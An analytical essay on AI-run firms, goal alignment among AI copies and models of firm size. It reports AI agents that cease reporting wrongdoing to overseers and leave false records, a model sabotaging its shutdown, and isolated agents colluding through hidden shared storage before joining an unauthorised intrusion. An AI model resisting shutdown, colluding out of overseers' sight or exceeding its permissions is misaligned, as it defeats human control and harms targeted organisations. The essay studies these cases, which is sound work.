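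None of these experiments trained the agents to share a goal. Avalon-M1-Mini comes closer, because its agents shared one reward. Zarov and colleagues ran three safety tests on the model at ten points during its training.

In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. None of the 2,400 agents did, though most considered it. At least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector at the first checkpoint, but from the next checkpoint on, this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. In the second, the agents consistently refused when colleagues pressed them to join a cyberattack, but the share of runs in which someone told the humans in charge fell from 77 per cent to zero. In the third, at least 99 per cent of engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68 per cent to about 37, then rose to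 53 by the end, which is not clearly different from the initial share.

The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting it because nothing in training rewarded them for telling outsiders, but the experiment can't confirm this. It included no comparable model trained to work alone, so the collective reward might not have caused the decline in reporting at all.

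Training agents on a shared reward also didn't make them trust each other in every situation. In one game, eight agents could each take a safe payoff or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who cooperated fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. Their reasoning showed more concern about what the others would do, like that of the players in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's effort games, but no more selfishness.

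### Different goals, or one goal and partial views

None of this refutes the premise if the agents were never goal-aligned in the strict sense, and there is good reason to think they weren't. Their developers trained them to follow instructions and keep to their assigned task, which gives them something closer to a role goal.

Good behaviour in a single agent doesn't prove that an organisation of such agents will behave well. When one agent does the whole job, its role goal is the same as the organisation's goal, so an agent that cares only about its assignment behaves just like one that cares about the final result. The two kinds of agent behave differently when somebody divides the job, which is when the gap appeared.

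An agent can have the right goal and still stay within its role, however. Suppose a coder sees a possible fault in a colleague's work and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is real. Changing the code gains 10 if the fault is real and loses 4 if it isn't, for an average loss of 1.2, so a goal-aligned coder should leave it alone. But reporting the fault to someone who can check and fix it gains 1.5 on average, after subtracting 0.5 for the effort of reporting. A goal-aligned agent with a partial view will therefore often refrain from acting on a possible problem, but it will rarely fail to report a serious one.

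The failures fall on both sides of that test. The reversed news ranking, the constraints that managers forgot to pass on, the early drift in Krishnan's company and the groups' settling on a word for no good reason all look like mistakes made by honest workers with partial views. Agents who cut objectors out of their emails, or who had the decisive evidence and left a false record in place, don't fit that description, because they knew enough to act and could easily have done so.

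A result from Srinivasan and colleagues complicates this division. They made every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, which should have closed the gap if role goals were its only cause, but the gap remained. Perhaps the agents gave the new instruction little weight, or each assumed that another coder would deal with the problem. Strict goal alignment would remove the first cause but not the second. To separate the two, an experimenter could let every agent see the complete system and its test results without changing anyone's role, and then change the roles without letting agents see more.

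The remedy that worked best, a safety lead, would still be useful to agents with perfectly aligned goals. The lead looked at the whole product and had the authority to change any part of it, which is unified control on a small scale. One agent can do that with eight coders, but with eight thousand the lead would have to rely on summaries, and whoever wrote them could leave out the constraint the lead was there to protect.

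## Models and forecasts of firms run by AI

Some writers expect AI to lift the limit on firm size, while others expect it to make firms smaller. Both groups assume AI workers will be capable, but they disagree about what limits firm size now and whether AI will reduce the cost of managing a firm more than the cost of using markets.

### A company of copied executives

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review the usual explanations for why firms stop growing and conclude that the obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People can explain only part of what they know, and most of them dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers could in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary.

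An AI firm might then grow within its industry, because its agents' work produces data it can use to improve every copy. It might also spread into other industries, if agents trained for one kind of work are also good at another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few firms that each operate in many industries.

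But the same chapter gives reasons to doubt the forecast. Nobody can be sure what goals training has given an AI agent, and developers typically train agents on narrow targets, such as the number of customers served. Such a target is a role goal, so today's agents don't meet the condition the forecast depends on.

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would plan products, review code and answer customers, and a central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what they learned. Patel thinks this firm would have no principal-agent problem, because every employee would work only for the company's profit. He was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

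Copying is supposed to remove the costs of conflicting interests in this firm, and merging what the copies learn is supposed to remove the information costs. But merging is hard because 30,000 copies produce 30,000 hours of experience every hour. A central copy that absorbed 1,000 hours of experience every hour would still miss 29 out of every 30. Training can process many records in parallel, which would help, but the central copy would still have no information about what happened after its last update.

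### Customers and shareholders

Patel doesn't think one "gigafirm" must take over the economy. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outer "loss function". In machine learning, a loss function measures a system's error, and training adjusts the system to reduce it. A firm's budgets and forecasts guide it from day to day, but only its profits and losses show whether they were any good.

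Suppose the central copy overrates thin phones with poor batteries. If customers can buy a rival's phone, the firm loses money and learns of its mistake. If the firm is the only seller, people who need a phone buy the thin one, and its profit hardly changes. This problem could arise well before the one in the calculation argument, which begins when a firm owns so much that its inputs no longer have market prices. Patel suggests that departments might compete on performance for money and computing power, but someone at the centre would have to decide how to measure it.

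His other exception, in a footnote, is that he expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI workers, who "suddenly know everything", and the shareholders, who know roughly nothing.

Copying adds to this problem. Suppose each manager has a 5 per cent chance of wanting something the shareholders would object to. A firm with 20 unrelated managers has one such manager on average, and 19 others who might report him. If the 20 managers are copies with identical aims, the average is the same, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them wants such a thing and a 5 per cent chance that they all do. If they all do, nobody inside the firm will report it, and the shareholders would have to rely on outside auditors, who would be reading records that the copies had written.

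So the conflict of interest in Patel's firm may only have moved, from inside the firm to between the firm and its owners. If the AI chief executive controls the firm, it can rob the shareholders even when every employee fully shares its goals.

### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already worked out how an organisation might keep its copies loyal. The copies were brain emulations, software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. He defined a superorganism as a group of related copies who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, dealt with intelligent software more generally.

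Such a group could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could test one saved version exhaustively for loyalty, then run as many copies of it as needed. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so the group would replace each copy before its values had changed much.

Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms. If copying drove wages down to the cost of running the software, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers. He also thought copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, which would make it easier for a single authority to control the world.

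Replacing copies loses some output, since each new copy has to catch up on the job. Suppose catching up takes two hours, and drifting values reduce a copy's output by another 0.04 per cent for every hour it has been running. Replacing copies every 10 hours wastes about 20 per cent of their output, nearly all of it on catching up. Replacing them every 2,000 hours wastes about 40 per cent, nearly all of it through drift. The best interval is 100 hours, which wastes 4 per cent. On these figures, keeping copies loyal takes little output, but it would take much more in a job that took weeks to learn.

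The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies adapt to the different jobs they do, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A firm that keeps restoring a single saved version loses much of that adaptation, and Hanson expected it to innovate less. If the firm lets its copies adapt, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

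Hanson also doubted that shared values were worth so much effort. People with the same goals can still coordinate badly, while property, contracts and trade help people cooperate even when their goals differ. He accepted that copies trained for the same range of tasks could work together somewhat more easily. But he thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations might become somewhat larger, not that one organisation could run a civilisation.

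In another post, *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson divided the possible answers to the selective-intervention puzzle into "can't" and "won't". Perhaps a division can't copy everything that makes an independent company work. Or perhaps it could, but chief executives won't allow it, because one who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and should probably earn less than the people running them. Hanson found the "won't" answers more plausible.

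If he is right about that, AI firms would have one less reason to stay small, since an AI headquarters needn't care about its pay or status. It might still interfere too much if it overrated its own judgement, as the economist Arnold Kling suggested chief executives do.

### A formula for the best firm size

None of these writers put a number on how large an AI firm could get. The model by Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind does, at least for an invented economy. It separates *competence*, which is how well workers do their tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well they work with each other. In the simplest version, each worker in a firm of m workers produces

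L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where L is the firm's competence, φ is the strength of the gains from dividing up the work, and y is the workers' average coordination. The middle factor rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of dividing one's attention among them. When y is below 1, the cost outweighs the benefit, and more so as the firm grows. Output per worker is then highest at the size

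m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75. The best size is 6 workers if y is 0.75, their figure for an ordinary worker, and about 57 if y is 0.97, their figure for a specialist coordinator.

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size. Imas and colleagues give the example of coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers with the opposite scores. In the model, a low score on either task sharply lowers a firm's competence, so a firm of six coders has a competence of only 1.8, while a firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5. The mixed firm produces nearly three times as much, but its best size is still six. Adding one coordinator, who is poor at both tasks, raises the best size to seven. By the same logic, AI that outdid every human at every task, but coordinated only as well as the average human, would work best in firms of about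 seven copies.

The table applies the formula to a firm with a competence of 1.

| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker at best size | Output per worker with a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 | 3.80 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 5.01 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 1.04 | no limit | keeps rising | 10.0 |

Imas and colleagues emphasise the sudden change when y passes 1, after which a bigger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. But the penalty for being too big has almost gone by then. When y is 0.99, a firm with a million workers produces only 7 per cent less per worker than one of the ideal size. Competitors could exploit that gap, but a firm without competitors might never notice it. When y is 1, a firm of 100 workers already gets 98 per cent of the possible output per worker, so it has little to gain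 by growing.

Demand limits a firm's size even when coordination doesn't. In the model's smaller market, customers won't buy more than 200 units at any price. If y is 1, about ten copies with a competence of 4 could make all 200, as could about six with a competence of 8. So better AI can shrink a firm that already serves its whole market. The model produces a single giant firm only where demand is practically unlimited.

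### What the formula assumes

Imas and colleagues assume, rather than derive, how coordination affects firm size, and they call their equation a little "ad hoc". Their general version instead makes the looser assumption that a large firm's output grows in proportion to its size raised to some power. If the power is above 1, the firm has no best size. That power combines the effects of limited attention, garbled messages and private interests, so the model can't show which of them AI would remove, or what would happen if AI removed only one.

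As Imas and colleagues say, whether AI will pass the threshold is an empirical question. The code output of the Avalon-M1 teams grew less than proportionally with team size, which would put them below the threshold. But teams of at most nine agents are weak evidence about firms with thousands.

A more basic problem is that the model treats a firm as a single team. According to the formula, two firms of six coders produce 59.5 units between them, and one firm of twelve produces 57.2. But an owner could buy both firms, leave them as two teams of six and still get 59.5, which the model doesn't allow for. The model is best understood as a theory of how many workers should work closely together. It doesn't determine how many such teams one authority can own, which depends on whether the authority can leave them alone.

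### Cheaper markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could also greatly reduce the other cost in Coase's account, that of using markets. An agent can search for suppliers, compare their terms and draft a contract far more cheaply than a purchasing department can. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain in slides on the same work that many of the costs of trading are labour costs, which AI lowers. If nothing else changed, firms would buy more from outside and make less themselves.

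Markets would still have transaction costs, though. Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion, and they expect agents to make prices harder to compare. If applying for a contract takes no effort or money, for example, a buyer who used to get 5 bids may get 5,000.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict smaller firms, at least in some industries. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the forecast. In their account, companies used to pay for a separate connection between each pair of software systems that had to work together. Fifty systems that all had to work together would need 1,225 connections. With a shared standard, each system needs to connect only once, and a company can replace one supplier's agent with another's at little cost.

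Someone still has to check the results. If a task involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of checking it at

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work. The company can reuse its tests, so γ is below 1. The second term is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, and q measures how closely they have to fit. If b and d are 1 and γ is one half, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2.2 to 6.6 when q is 0.01, and from 3.6 to 29.6 when q is 0.1. Work such as research and marketing copy should therefore be easy to split among many small suppliers, while a bank's core ledger should not.

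Klein and Wieczorek's main argument for small firms is that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep an AI tax adviser current. A specialist can spread that cost over 200 clients, at $5,000 each, while a company that builds its own adviser pays the full million. They therefore expect firms to break up in fast-changing fields such as law, medicine and software, and to consolidate in stable ones such as logistics.

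This is a good argument against a medium-sized company making everything itself, but a much weaker one against very large firms, because an owner of all 200 clients would also pay the million only once. Klein and Wieczorek add that failing teams survive inside big firms because of office politics and people's concern for their careers, but goal-aligned workers would not have those motives. They also expect a few massive companies to run the standards that all the small suppliers use.

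### Which cost falls faster

As with Coase's example of the telephone, the effect of AI on firm size depends on whether it cuts the cost of using the market or the cost of organising transactions inside the firm by more. Suppose a firm pays $10 for each transaction on the market, and the nth transaction costs 4 + 0.06n dollars to organise inside. The firm stops after 100 transactions, when the inside cost reaches $10.

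| What AI does | Market cost | Cost of the nth transaction inside | Transactions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | 4 + 0.06n | 100 |
| Halves both costs | $5 | 2 + 0.03n | 100 |
| Cuts market costs by 80% and halves internal costs | $2 | 2 + 0.03n | 0 |
| Halves market costs and cuts internal costs by 80% | $5 | 0.8 + 0.012n | 350 |
| Halves market costs and makes internal costs rise a tenth as fast | $5 | 4 + 0.006n | 167 |

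If AI cuts the cost of transacting inside the firm and the cost of using markets in the same proportion, the firm stays the same size, however large the savings. The last row is closest to what Imas and colleagues mean by better coordination. In that row, the first transaction inside the firm costs as much as before, but the cost of each further transaction rises so slowly that the firm grows even though markets have become much cheaper.

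Goal alignment gives larger firms an advantage because it could eliminate the costs of conflicting interests within a firm, but not between firms. AI makes haggling between two separate firms cheaper, but however good their AI agents are, the firms still have different owners, and each agent will try to get the better price.

However, AI agents may be able to make promises that people can't. Hadfield and Koh cite research on programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. A supplier could let a buyer inspect its pricing code and check that the code would not raise prices once the buyer depended on the supplier. That would remove one of the main reasons for the buyer to acquire the supplier.

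Headquarters could use the same method to show a division exactly when it would intervene. Making credible commitments might therefore become easier within firms as well as between them. In either case, the promise is only as credible as the guarantee that nobody will replace the code, and an owner normally has the right to replace it.

The two forecasts also measure size differently. Klein and Wieczorek point out that WhatsApp had about 55 employees when it served 450 million users. A firm that replaces its staff with software can have fewer employees while its share of the economy grows. The relevant measure for unified control is how much activity one authority has the right to direct.

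### Whether copies want the same thing

Both Patel's firm and any large gain from goal alignment depend on copies having the same goal. Copies of a model start with identical parameters, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's goals also come from its instructions, its memories and the user's request. These differ from copy to copy, so a group of copies may have shared goals, competing goals or a mix of both.

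Arbel and colleagues, who are lawyers and a philosopher, study whom to hold responsible when one of many agents breaks the law. They point out that some goals refer to the agent itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want to be the one who helps the user, not merely want the user to get help. Two copies with that goal would fail the name-swapping test for goal alignment, even though their instructions were identically worded.

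This weakens Shulman's method of testing one version and running many copies of it. The method works well if all the copies have the same job and instructions. In a firm that divides its work, an engineering copy and a sales copy have different instructions and learn different things, so we learn less about one by testing the other. Suppose one copy in a hundred misunderstands its purpose badly enough to destroy work worth 2,000, for an average loss of 20 per copy. A test that costs 5 per copy and catches four fifths of the bad ones reduces the total to 9 per copy, 5 for the test and 4 in remaining losses. If each copy produces work worth 100, the firm still loses 9 per cent of its output.

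Copies may also agree with each other but not with their controller. Arbel and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they read that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about what happens to their copies, though the wording may just have made shutdown sound more serious. If the members of a workforce did care about each other's survival, they could be very well coordinated and hard to control.

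Something like this happened in July 2026, according to Imas and colleagues. About 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but the agents did coordinate on a large scale, for a purpose that nobody in charge had chosen.

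Arbel and colleagues' proposed solution is a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Its AI managers would control its money and computing power, so they would have good reason to give authority only to agents that shared their goals. They would review what they had delegated, audit their subordinates and test each new copy. Hadfield and Koh hoped AI would make this kind of monitoring unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues expect some managers to trust the wrong agents, and rely on competition to drive those managers' companies out of business. A firm that had absorbed all its rivals would face no competition, so its managers could go on trusting the wrong copies until the money ran out.
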